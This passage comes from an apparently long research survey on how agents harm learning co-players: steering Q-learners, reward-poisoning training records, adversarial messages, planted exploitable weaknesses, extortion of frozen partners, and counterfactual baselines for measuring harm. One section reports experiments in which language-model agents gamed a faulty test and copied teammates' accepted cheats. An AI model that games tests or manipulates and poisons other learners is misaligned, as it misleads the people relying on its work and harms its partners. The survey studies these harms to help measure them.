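Suppose the mixing has left the learner with estimates of 0.5 for *a* and 0.6 for abstaining. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will abstain forever, because abstaining still earns 0.6 and gives no sign that anything has changed. If it instead tries *a* in 1% of rounds, each try now earns 1. With a step size of 0.1, three tries raise its estimate for *a* to 0.55, 0.595 and then about 0.64, which is above 0.6. Those tries take 300 rounds on average, and by then the learner has lost about 120. If the mixing had lasted 100 rounds, a frozen co-player would have lost 50 in total.

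Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learners can get stuck in a similar way without anyone manipulating them. In their model, firms repeatedly set prices after seeing the previous period's prices. Once the firms stop experimenting, prices above the competitive level can become permanent. When all the Q-values start at zero, this happens because the firms never learn that undercutting is profitable. The competitive price can become permanent in the same way, so the outcome depends on what the firms happened to try early on. High prices benefit these firms at their customers' expense, but the same mechanism can preserve a habit that harms the learner.

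Neural networks can also retain the effects of a bad training partner. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), learners trained on simple video games with a partner that made only legal moves but sometimes let them benefit from a particular mistake. This gave the learners a weakness that later opponents could exploit. In the game Surround, an opponent that knew about the weakness could provoke the mistake 83.2% of the time. After the learner had trained for 128,000 more steps with normal players, the opponent still succeeded 69.5% of the time, and provoking the mistake cut the learner's return from 9.4 to 3.1.

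Testing the learner with ordinary opponents may not reveal such a weakness. In Pong, one affected learner averaged 18.8 points against a normal opponent, and a normally trained learner averaged 18.9. Against an opponent that exploited the weakness, the affected learner averaged as little as 11.9. To detect this kind of harm, evaluators would have to test the learner with several kinds of later partner, not only the one that trained it.

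### Steering a Q-learner step by step

A strategist that knows how a Q-learner works can also adapt its play as the learner's estimates change. In *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024), the strategist knows the payoffs and the learning rule and sees every action. It can therefore calculate the learner's current estimates and plan how to change them. Like M-FOS, it treats the learner as part of a larger game, but it computes its plan from this knowledge instead of learning by trial and error.

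In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategist replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% because the strategist defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The strategist's average payoff was 0.205, compared with 0.104 for the Q-learner it replaced. In a zero-sum game with four actions, the strategist raised its average payoff from 0.447 to 0.534, so its opponent lost another 0.087.

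With two Q-learners, each learner's average rose from 0.159 to 0.240 when all three players had the same objective, and fell from 0.147 to 0.081 when the strategist's objective was opposed to theirs. These figures probably include some direct harm, because a player that knows its opponent's current estimates can predict the opponent's next move fairly well, which would be an advantage even if the estimates never changed.

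### Falsified training data

An attacker can also manipulate learners without playing. Offline learners train on a fixed record of past games. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who changes the rewards in that record. The attacker tries to make each player's target action look best whatever the other players do. The learners then adopt it as long as they avoid actions that are always worse than another.

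In the earlier stag hunt, for example, suppose the outsider changes the recorded reward for hunting hare beside a stag hunter from 3 to 4.1. Learners that train on this record will hunt hare and get 3 each instead of 4. The same thing happened when an outsider promised hare hunters an extra 1.1, but this outsider only has to edit the data.

Wu and colleagues measure the size of such an attack by the total change to the recorded rewards, and show how to find the smallest attack efficiently. Targeting the players jointly can require a much smaller change than targeting each one separately. But the record must include every combination of actions in every state, or the attack will fail against some learners.

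Attacks during live training have limits too. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that in some games, an attacker cannot efficiently achieve certain targets if it can only interfere with the learners' actions, or if it can only change rewards and must keep them within fixed bounds.

Learners can partly protect themselves against false data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from records of which of two past episodes each agent preferred, when an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the records. Its methods bound the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The part of the bound due to corruption is almost proportional to ε if the data cover the game thoroughly, but grows with √ε if they cover only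 an equilibrium and each player's departures from it. In the second case, reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% only halves that part of the bound.

The methods with these guarantees take too much computation to be practical, though Nika and colleagues give a faster one for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Players with a small Nash gap can also still settle on a worse convention, such as both hunting hare in the stag hunt.

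### Messages that don't affect the game

Even messages with no effect on the game can influence a learner. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a sender adds a message to what the learner observes. The message is always the same for a given state of the game, and it does not change the rewards or what happens next. The sender cannot hide anything from the learner or see its actions.

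A learner that stores a separate policy for every combination of state and message cannot be manipulated this way, as long as it starts with the same policy for every message. Each state always comes with the same message, so the message is only an extra label. But a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update made in one state can change the learner's behaviour in another.

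Lu and colleagues trained senders by testing their messages on very large numbers of new learners, over eight million in the simplest task. In tasks such as balancing a pole, learners that received these messages scored much lower during training than learners that received random messages or only zeros. The researchers found that updates from early in an episode worked against updates from later in the same episode. When senders were trained to help instead, their learners improved faster than usual.

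The harmful messages worked because the researchers had chosen them for their effect over the learner's whole training. The researchers also tried a sender that kept adjusting its messages during that training. This sender had more freedom because its messages could vary at random, but it did not plan for how the learner would change. The learner eventually learned to ignore it.

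## Does a partner with frozen weights still learn?

A partner with frozen weights can still learn if it has a memory. Its next action depends on both its weights and its record of what has happened so far, and that record keeps changing. A bot that remembers the current episode, or a language model that reads a transcript, may therefore behave quite differently by the end of an episode because of what the focal agent did.

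A partner that reacts within an episode keeps the same policy, so any loss it suffers counts as direct harm. But the loss can arise in much the same way as harm through learning, because the focal agent's early moves change how the partner plays later.

### Bots that react within an episode

The simplest case is the bot in Clean Up that cleans the river only if others do. Agapiou and colleagues describe several versions. One starts cleaning when at least two other players are cleaning, and a more "suspicious" one waits for three. A "nice" one cleans for at least the first 200 steps, whatever the others do.

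In one scenario, two visitors join five suspicious bots. The visitors need to help clean only once, at the start. After that, each bot sees enough other bots cleaning to carry on, and the visitors can eat apples for the rest of the episode. According to the description, it takes three cleaners to start this, but there are only two visitors, so one of the numbers is presumably wrong. The bots do all the later cleaning, but they may still be better off than if nobody had started, because apples stop growing when the river gets too dirty.

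Other bots react in ways that are easier to exploit. The "gullible" bots in a version of rock, paper, scissors trained to play the best response to opponents that stick to one choice. Agapiou and colleagues call them weak opponents, presumably because a player can feint by preparing one choice, waiting for the bot to respond, and then switching. Some bots in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be influenced for the better. They defect until the focal agent punishes them, then switch to tit-for-tat.

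The bots' returns would show all these effects, as they would other direct harm. The influence ends with the episode because the bots keep no memory of it.

### Memory and weights compared

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of adapting directly, though for agents working alone. The researchers tested a nine-billion-parameter language model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or faulty queries to one database. Some agents kept transcripts of earlier attempts in their context, the text that the model reads before it acts. Others updated a small set of added weights, and some did both. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

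Without adaptation, the agent solved 28.8% of the tasks on average. It solved 49.4% with transcripts alone, a larger gain than with reinforcement learning alone, and 51.6% with both. With transcripts, the agent looked up less information but also often skipped checks that the current task needed. Adding reinforcement learning helped restore those checks.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and Agrawal (2026) are more doubtful about learning from context alone. They describe it as fast and light on resources, but typically unable to match the gains from training. Training, however, may make a model forget earlier skills and become less able to learn new ones. The two papers' findings may conflict less than they seem to, because each of Mirtaheri and colleagues' settings had only 21 to 44 tasks, which gave the weight updates little time to improve performance.

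For a co-player, the main differences are these:

| | Adaptation in context | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Can start with the next action | Usually builds up over many episodes |
| **After a memory reset** | Gone, unless notes or a shared record survive | Still there |
| **Spread** | To later partners and tasks that share the same record | To any later partner or task, sometimes at the cost of older skills |
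| **Reversal** | Complete if someone deletes the record | Requires retraining or a saved copy from before |

How long an influence lasts in context depends on what the partner remembers. In the L and R game, each player gets 2 if both choose R, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. Suppose a partner with frozen weights plays R if it has no memories or if at least a third of the co-player moves it remembers were R, and otherwise plays L. This is the best response if the other player keeps behaving as the partner remembers. The partner plays 100 rounds with focal agent A, which always plays L, so the partner also plays L from the second round on. Then an agent that always plays R replaces A.

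| What the partner remembers | What it loses after the change |
|---|---|
| **Nothing**, because someone cleared its memory | 0 |
| **The last ten rounds** | 8 |
| **Every round so far** | 100 |
| **Only the first ten rounds** | 2 per round until someone clears its memory |

With a complete memory, the partner needs 50 rounds of R to outweigh the 100 rounds of L, and it loses 2 in each of those 50. With only the first ten rounds in memory, it never notices the change. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried both kinds of limited memory. Some of their agents dropped the oldest transcripts to make room for new ones, while others stopped adding transcripts once they reached their limit.

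With a step size of 0.1 and episodes of 100 rounds, a gradient learner that A had taught to play L would lose 600 points in the same situation. Clearing its memory would not help, because the habit is in its parameters.

### Extorting a partner whose weights never change

An agent can exploit a partner solely through how the partner adapts in context, as Weis and colleagues showed in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs are each 2 higher than the ones used so far, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each player 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1.

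Their agents were small neural networks that read the whole game so far. The main type learned to predict the next action, outcome and reward. To choose a move, it used these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, and then favoured the actions that turned out better:

chance of an action ∝ predicted chance × exp(β × estimated return)

Here β sets how strongly the estimated return counts. The researchers then retrained the network on all the games it had played, so that its improved choices became its new predictions. They repeated the main experiments with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

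First, an agent was trained only against random opponents, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating. The agent did not know which opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves. It learned to find the best response within a single game.

Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one only against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner, taking the larger share of the reward once the frozen agent had adapted. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, slightly less than each player would have earned from full cooperation. In the A2C experiment, it averaged about 1.25. A player's average payoff in this game is twice its partner's cooperation rate minus its own, so the frozen partner in that experiment cannot have averaged more than 0.5.

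In the third experiment, two extortioners trained with each other. Within each game, each agent's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative. The weight updates then reinforced this change, so the agents also became more cooperative from one game to the next. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection.

In the full training method, an agent plays half its games against random opponents and half against another learning agent. Because it must adapt to the random opponents, it remains open to extortion by the other learner. The two learners extort each other, which leads both to cooperate.

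Two further experiments tested this explanation by removing part of the method, and both ended in mutual defection:

- **No need to infer the opponent:** The researchers told each agent the probabilities of any random opponent it faced, and marked the other learning agent with a row of zeros.
- **No random opponents:** The learning agents trained only with each other.

The first result is stronger evidence that in-context adaptation matters, because the agents still met the same variety of opponents. In the second experiment, the researchers also changed the games that the main type of agent had first practised on, so the result does not isolate the effect of the opponents.

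A benchmark could easily include the frozen partner from the second experiment, and reporting the partner's return would expose the extortion. But the partner would start every new game unchanged, so the test could not show how a longer relationship would develop. When two extortioners played each other and both kept updating their weights, they moved towards cooperation instead.

### When agents fail to adapt

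An agent with a long memory does not necessarily use it well. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OvercookedV2. Only the focal agent is supposed to adapt. The researchers kept the partner's policy fixed so they could study that adaptation on its own. The benchmark therefore cannot show how the focal agent would affect a partner that learns.

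Jing and colleagues mainly tested two methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to imitate records of another agent's learning, from its early, unskilled episodes to its later, skilled ones, so that the network might improve in the same way with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of past play. The training data came from play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates followed hand-written rules, and each played 100 episodes with the focal agent.

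| Average return | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm Distillation** | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| **Decision-Pretrained Transformer** | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| **Random actions** | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents did little or no better than an agent acting at random, and their returns hardly changed between the first 20 episodes and the last 20. Longer memories, larger networks and direct access to the partner's actions didn't fix this. Most of the random agent's score came from teammates that could finish a dish by themselves. In the hardest familiar kitchen, the random agent scored 0 and both trained agents scored below 0, so they hindered their partners.

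Weis and colleagues' agents had a much easier task. They had to infer at most five probabilities from a simple game, and their random opponents were of the kind they had trained with. Larger models can also have trouble. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that language models could encode a new pattern from their context and still fail to use it, and that even the best models they tested were unreliable. Evaluators therefore need to check that a frozen model adapts in their game before using it in place of a learner.

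### Cheating picked up from teammates

Language models with fixed weights can still change their behaviour sharply after a single example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models with fixed weights. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

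Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

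Teammates were only one cause of the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Correcting the record only partly undid the influence. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked better, but mainly before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

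Two experiments show how far the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record:

| Who solved the second problem | After an accepted cheat | After an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| **The same agent, in the same conversation** | 70% cheated | 32% cheated |
| **A new agent, with the first agent's notes** | 39% cheated | 32% cheated |

The handover removed about four fifths of the difference, as one would expect if the influence was mostly in the conversation. A test that clears an agent's context after each problem would miss most of this effect.

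Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used, and on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A scripted teammate would write the same code whatever it saw in the record, so a test with such teammates would not detect this influence. With language models as teammates, the usual scores could be misleading. A successful cheat passes the visible tests, so a teammate that copies it appears to do better, while whoever needs the program to work is worse off. To detect the problem, evaluators have to check the partners' behavior as well as their scores.

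Vaid's results show that the agents behaved differently, but not that the agents themselves lost anything. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments also leave open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered the data used to train later models.

### Which partners reveal which harms

If evaluators report each partner's own return and check its conduct, the choice of partner determines which harms they can find.

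| Test partner | Harms it can reveal |
|---|---|
| **Always makes the same moves** | Theft, obstruction and other losses that don't depend on a reaction |
| **Frozen weights, with memory of one episode** | Extortion, feints and steering within that episode |
| **Frozen weights, with memory of many episodes** | Influence that builds up slowly or carries over to the next partner or task |
| **Weights updated between episodes** | Bad habits that survive a memory reset, lost skills, and weaknesses that later opponents can exploit |

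Many agents in use are language models with fixed weights and a stored record of past work. If the focal agent will meet agents like these, they are the right partners to test it with. They are also convenient for studying conventions, which a pair may have to settle in its first few messages.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of language models solve a maze when each could see only half of it. In one failed attempt, one model wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. Weaker models did much better when a stronger model took the opening turns before handing over to them. Early influence on a partner with fixed weights can therefore help it as well as harm it.

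In-context partners substitute best for partners that train when both would end up with the same response, such as cooperating with an extortioner. Even then, the two adapt at different speeds, which can distort the result in either direction. M-FOS pushed a gradient learner's payoff below −2 per round by changing its own policy before the learner could catch up. A partner that found its best response within a few rounds would lose less, so a test with it would understate the harm. Conversely, a single accepted cheat changed the behavior of many language models, whereas one example might hardly move a learner with a small step size.

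Some harms require weight updates. The senders in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* slowed learning by making a network's updates interfere with each other, which cannot happen to a partner with frozen weights. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, learners kept most of their weakness through further training with normal players, whereas a weakness that existed only in a partner's context would disappear as soon as someone cleared that context.

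Human partners react within a game and keep habits afterwards, and evaluators cannot reset them. The students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse only after the researchers took it away, so a test partner that forgot each session when it ended would not have shown this harm.

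## Worse off than what? Choosing a baseline for harm to a learner

The naive learner paired with M-FOS got −2.14 per round, slightly less than it would have got with another naive learner and far less than with steady cooperation. How much M-FOS harmed it therefore depends on the baseline, which is the alternative outcome that evaluators compare with the actual one. For some agents, whether there was any harm at all depends on the baseline. The same problem arises in medicine and law, and two groups of computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm that handle it differently.

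### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so their definition names a default action:

harm = Σ P(y* under the default action, given what happened) × max(0, utility of y* − actual utility)

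The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the expected values are linked:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points more than without treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its 30-point gain is a benefit of 40 points minus a harm of 10.

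Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, which depends on the situation. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, turns this into an amount:

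harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility)

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest number that any of them gives. For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, who die although treatment 2 would have cured them, and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. For that doctor, Richens and colleagues would make treatment 1 the default if clinical guidelines require it.

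### From one outcome to a course of learning

Both definitions compare single outcomes, but a learner has a return in every episode, and its early partners affect what it earns later. The comparison can be extended by giving two identical learners different partners and adding up the differences. Let θ be the focal agent's policy and θ₀ the policy of a baseline agent. In episode t, the learner's parameters are φₜ with the focal agent and φₜ⁰ with the baseline agent, starting from the same values. Then

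path loss = Σₜ [R(θ₀, φₜ⁰) − R(θ, φₜ)]

A positive total means that the learner lost by meeting the focal agent, and a negative one means that it gained.

In the L and R game, A always plays L and B copies the learner's last move. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 earns 4.50 over six episodes with A and 8.84 with B. If B is the baseline, A's path loss is 4.34 after six episodes and grows by 1 in every later episode.

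These returns are exact, so one run with each partner is enough. Where chance plays a part, the baseline is a distribution of outcomes, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out for its simulated worlds, and evaluators need many runs. The average path loss is expected harm minus expected benefit, so a larger benefit to some learners can hide a serious harm to others.

To separate the two, evaluators must know how the same learner would have done with each partner. Richens and colleagues note that this is possible in simulations, where the random events are known. With people, evaluators see only one outcome per person, so those who know only the averages can only set limits on the harm. In the medical example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 20% die under either treatment, so each treatment harms at most 20%, although the true figures are 0% and 10%.

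The path measure does not depend on what the focal agent intended or expected, which would be hard to establish. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers cannot determine from behaviour alone how harmful an AI system believes its decisions are.

### Candidate baselines

The table applies several baselines to the learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The last column is for the learner that played against the version of M-FOS Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm. That learner averaged −1.69. Negative losses are gains.

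| Baseline | Learner's payoff | Loss with M-FOS | Loss with the genetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before contact:** two untrained players | −1.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| **Copy of the learner** | −1.98 | 0.16 | −0.29 |
| **Equilibrium:** mutual defection | −2 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| **Default policy:** LOLA | −1.52 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| **Best outcome for both:** mutual cooperation | −1 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| **Best outcome for the learner:** it defects, its partner cooperates | 0 | 2.14 | 1.69 |

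M-FOS harmed its learner by all of these baselines, though the largest loss is about fifteen times the smallest. The genetic version harmed its learner by only some of them.

The table omits the baseline of having no focal agent because the prisoner's dilemma needs two players. This baseline makes more sense in a larger world such as Clean Up, where evaluators could leave a seat empty. But it can also be far too lenient. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a lone cook earns nothing, so any partner that ever helps deliver a dish beats the baseline.

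Comparing the learner with its own state before contact ignores what would have happened anyway. Two naive learners that drift into mutual defection would each appear to have harmed the other by about 0.5, even though any two such learners do the same. The comparison can also hide harm. A student who ends the term slightly better at mathematics than she started might have learned twice as much without a chatbot.

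*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen when such a baseline becomes a training objective. In one simulation, a robot crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the robot is penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it.

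Pairing the learner with a copy of itself is easy, but it sets a low standard in games where ordinary learners do badly together. An equilibrium value doesn't depend on any particular partner, but many games have several equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard would be −1 per round under mutual tit-for-tat but −2 under mutual defection. The learner's best possible outcome is too demanding as a general standard, because in this game its partner would have to accept −3 in every round.

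A default policy seems the most useful main baseline for a benchmark, since it matches the decision of whether to deploy this agent or another one. The evaluators should choose the default before the test, so that developers can't pick whichever one makes their agent look best. A poor default can still make poor behaviour look acceptable, so reporting the payoff that the learner could have guaranteed itself without learning, which is −2 here, also helps.

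The baseline can also be a range, such as the default interval that Beckers and colleagues suggest. An outcome below the interval is a harm, one above it is a benefit, and one within it is neither. If the interval runs from −2 to −1, M-FOS harmed its learner by 0.14, while the genetic version neither harmed nor benefited its learner.

Shaper's effect on its learner also depends on the baseline. In the Melting Pot version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up earning 21.49 per episode, which is 15.93 more than with another ordinary learner but 2.86 less than with Good Shepherd. In the Coin Game, it earned 3.61 less than with an ordinary learner and 5.62 less than with M-FOS. According to Khan and colleagues, these are returns after training had settled, so they leave out the 20 early episodes in which Shaper took almost all the coins. Even if the learner earned nothing in 20 episodes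 of the Melting Pot game, instead of the 5.56 per episode it would have earned with an ordinary learner, seven episodes at the later level would make up the loss.

### Splitting the loss into direct and learned parts

Once evaluators have a total, they may want to know how much of it is direct harm and how much is harm through learning. Two things differ between the runs, the partner and the learner's policy, and the answer can depend on which one they change first. If they change the partner first,

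direct part = R(θ₀, φ⁰) − R(θ, φ⁰)

learned part = R(θ, φ⁰) − R(θ, φ)

If they change the learner's policy first,

learned part = R(θ₀, φ⁰) − R(θ₀, φ)

direct part = R(θ₀, φ) − R(θ, φ)

The two parts add up to the same total either way. In the matching game, the focal agent's random play teaches the learner to abstain, which lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.6. The table also shows the first six episodes of the L and R game, with A as the focal agent and B as the baseline.

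| | Total loss | Partner changed first | Learner changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game**, per round | 0.4 | Direct 0.5, learned −0.1 | Direct 0, learned 0.4 |
| **L and R game**, six episodes | 4.34 | Direct 7.70, learned −3.36 | Direct 0.15, learned 4.19 |

In the matching game, abstaining earns 0.1 more than playing *a* with the manipulating peer, so learning looks like a defence. But abstaining earns 0.4 less than playing *a* with a normal peer, so the whole loss comes from what the learner learned.

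Both calculations are correct. The first shows whether the learner adapted sensibly to the partner it had, and the second shows how much worse off its new habit will leave it with a normal partner. The second is the right one to report for harm that outlasts the pairing. Averaging the two orders would give 0.25 direct and 0.15 learned, but those figures don't correspond to any situation the learner could be in.

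The order makes no difference in the first episode of the L and R game, because neither learner has learned anything yet. The whole 0.25 gap between A and B in that episode is direct.

The order also doesn't matter if each player's choices affect the payoff separately, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS cooperated more than a naive partner did, which raised the learner's payoff by about 0.77 per round. But the learner also cooperated more, which lowered its payoff by about 0.93, and the difference is the loss of 0.16. This calculation holds both cooperation rates fixed, although M-FOS would have cooperated less with a learner that defected.

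Richens and colleagues also define harm along separate causal paths, and the matching game shows why evaluators should not report only the harm along each path. Measuring the direct path means changing the peer back to normal but leaving the learner abstaining, which gives 0.6, the same as before. Measuring the path through learning means restoring the old habit but leaving the peer mixing, which gives 0.5. With average payoffs as the utility, neither path shows any harm, yet the total harm is 0.4, because the learner recovers only if both the peer and the habit change back.

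A shortcut that compares the two partners afresh in each episode, using the learner's current policy, has a similar flaw. In the L and R game it gives a loss of only 0.15 over six episodes, because each new comparison starts with a learner that A has already taught to play L. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same error with a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. If the baseline omits only the robot's latest action, it already includes the broken vase by the time the vase falls and breaks. They correct this by running the situations with and without the latest action forward and comparing what follows.

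### How long to keep counting

Some lessons lower the learner's reward at first and raise it later. Suppose a learner in the L and R game starts at p = 0.1 and meets D, which always plays R. The baseline is C, which plays the best response to the learner's current policy.

| Episodes counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Path loss with D** | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

An evaluator who stopped after three episodes would conclude that D harms learners, although D is teaching this learner the better convention. The students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern, appearing to benefit at first but ending up worse off. Evaluators should therefore keep counting returns after the focal agent has left, preferably until the difference between the two learners' returns stops changing.

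They may settle at different levels, and the total loss then grows without limit. Evaluators can instead report the loss per episode, or discount later episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss of 1 per episode adds up to 10, and with 0.99 it adds up to 100. The discount factor can therefore matter as much as the baseline. It should reflect how long the learner is likely to keep the habit, which depends heavily on its learning rule.

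### Contests, changed goals and hidden losers

In a contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a baseline of equal scores would count every win as harm. In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner, which would have broken even against a copy of itself and lost 0.02 per round to LOLA. Players of such games normally accept the risk of losing. The effect on the loser's later play is more informative than the score, because a player can lose every match and still become stronger.

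The measure also depends on the learner wanting the same things throughout. Most artificial learners do, because their reward function stays the same, but people's preferences can change with experience. Suppose a person values a fast game at 2 and a careful one at 1, and after months with a slow partner values them the other way round. If all her games are now careful, she has lost 1 per game by her old preferences and gained 1 by her new ones. Richens and colleagues describe a proposal for training agents without counting any utility gained by changing the user's preferences. An evaluator could similarly score the outcome by the original preferences, but this would be unfair to a teacher whose pupil has come to enjoy music. The evaluator can at least report both figures so that readers can see the difference.

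An average gain can also hide losses for some learners. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of individuals who do worse under the option that is better on average. Suppose learners in the L and R game start at values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B replaces A. Only those that start below 1/3 lose, so the harm rate of B is one third. The individual losses are small. For example, a learner that starts at 0.2 loses about 0.18 in total.

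Beckers and colleagues would add a fixed penalty to the total harm if the average harm in some identified group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. The group can be a single individual. In the Snowdrift games, for example, such a penalty could make it count as a failure when Shapers leave a naive learner to shovel the snow.

### Objections to counterfactual accounts

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. Comparing what happened to Bob with what would have happened without Alice implies that she did him no harm, since he would have lost his clubs anyway. Where exploitation is common, the same comparison implies that an agent does no harm by exploiting a learner, since the learner's next partner would have exploited it too.

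Richens and colleagues reply by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. She did not rob Bob, so without Alice's robbery he would still have his clubs. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict with a theory of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed. A benchmark can avoid most of the problem by choosing a baseline agent that does not itself exploit others.

The two groups disagree about which facts may stay fixed. Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of causal paths gives the modeler too much freedom. Richens and colleagues respond with an example in which an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the rescue would have worked if the first sharpshooter had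 still not fired.

Another objection is that such comparisons count every failure to help as a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both groups answer that nobody owed Robin the clubs, so the default is that he doesn't get them. If Robin had paid for them in advance, the default would be that he does. The same reasoning applies to C, which leaves its learner playing L when D would have taught it to play R. If C is an ordinary teammate, it has merely failed to help, but if its developers sold it as a tutor, there is a stronger case that it harmed the learner.

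Extortion raises the question of whether an action counts as harm if it prevents something worse. The learner paired with the extortioner described earlier got −1.57, more than the −2 of mutual defection. Suppose the default utility is −1. If the extortioner's only alternative was to defect, the formula from *Quantifying Harm* gives no harm. If it could also have played tit-for-tat, the harm is 0.57. Evaluators therefore have to state both the default utility and which policies they consider available to the focal agent.

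A default action can also conceal harm when it is the action the agent took. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues would compare the outcome with no treatment, because the question is what the drug did, regardless of the doctor's duty. Similarly, a company that used its current agent as the baseline for testing that same agent would always find no harm.

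According to Beckers and colleagues, the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that other concepts should replace it. Benchmark designers can largely take his advice. They can report that a learner earned 0.16 less per round with M-FOS than with another naive learner, which is clear and testable whether or not anyone calls the difference harm.

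## How could a test with learning co-players be built?

Researchers have already built most parts of such a test, usually for other purposes. They have run fixed agents alongside partners that keep learning, and in 2026 they began testing agents with partners that adapt. They have rarely scored the partner or checked how well it does after the focal agent leaves.

### The Good Shepherd

Balaguer and colleagues objected that tests with fixed co-players ignore how people adapt to an institution. They wanted to build "mechanisms" that do well with participants who learn, and they trained them with two nested loops:

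1. In the inner loop, a participant with a random starting policy plays repeatedly with the mechanism, whose policy stays fixed. After each game, the participant takes a gradient step to raise its own return.
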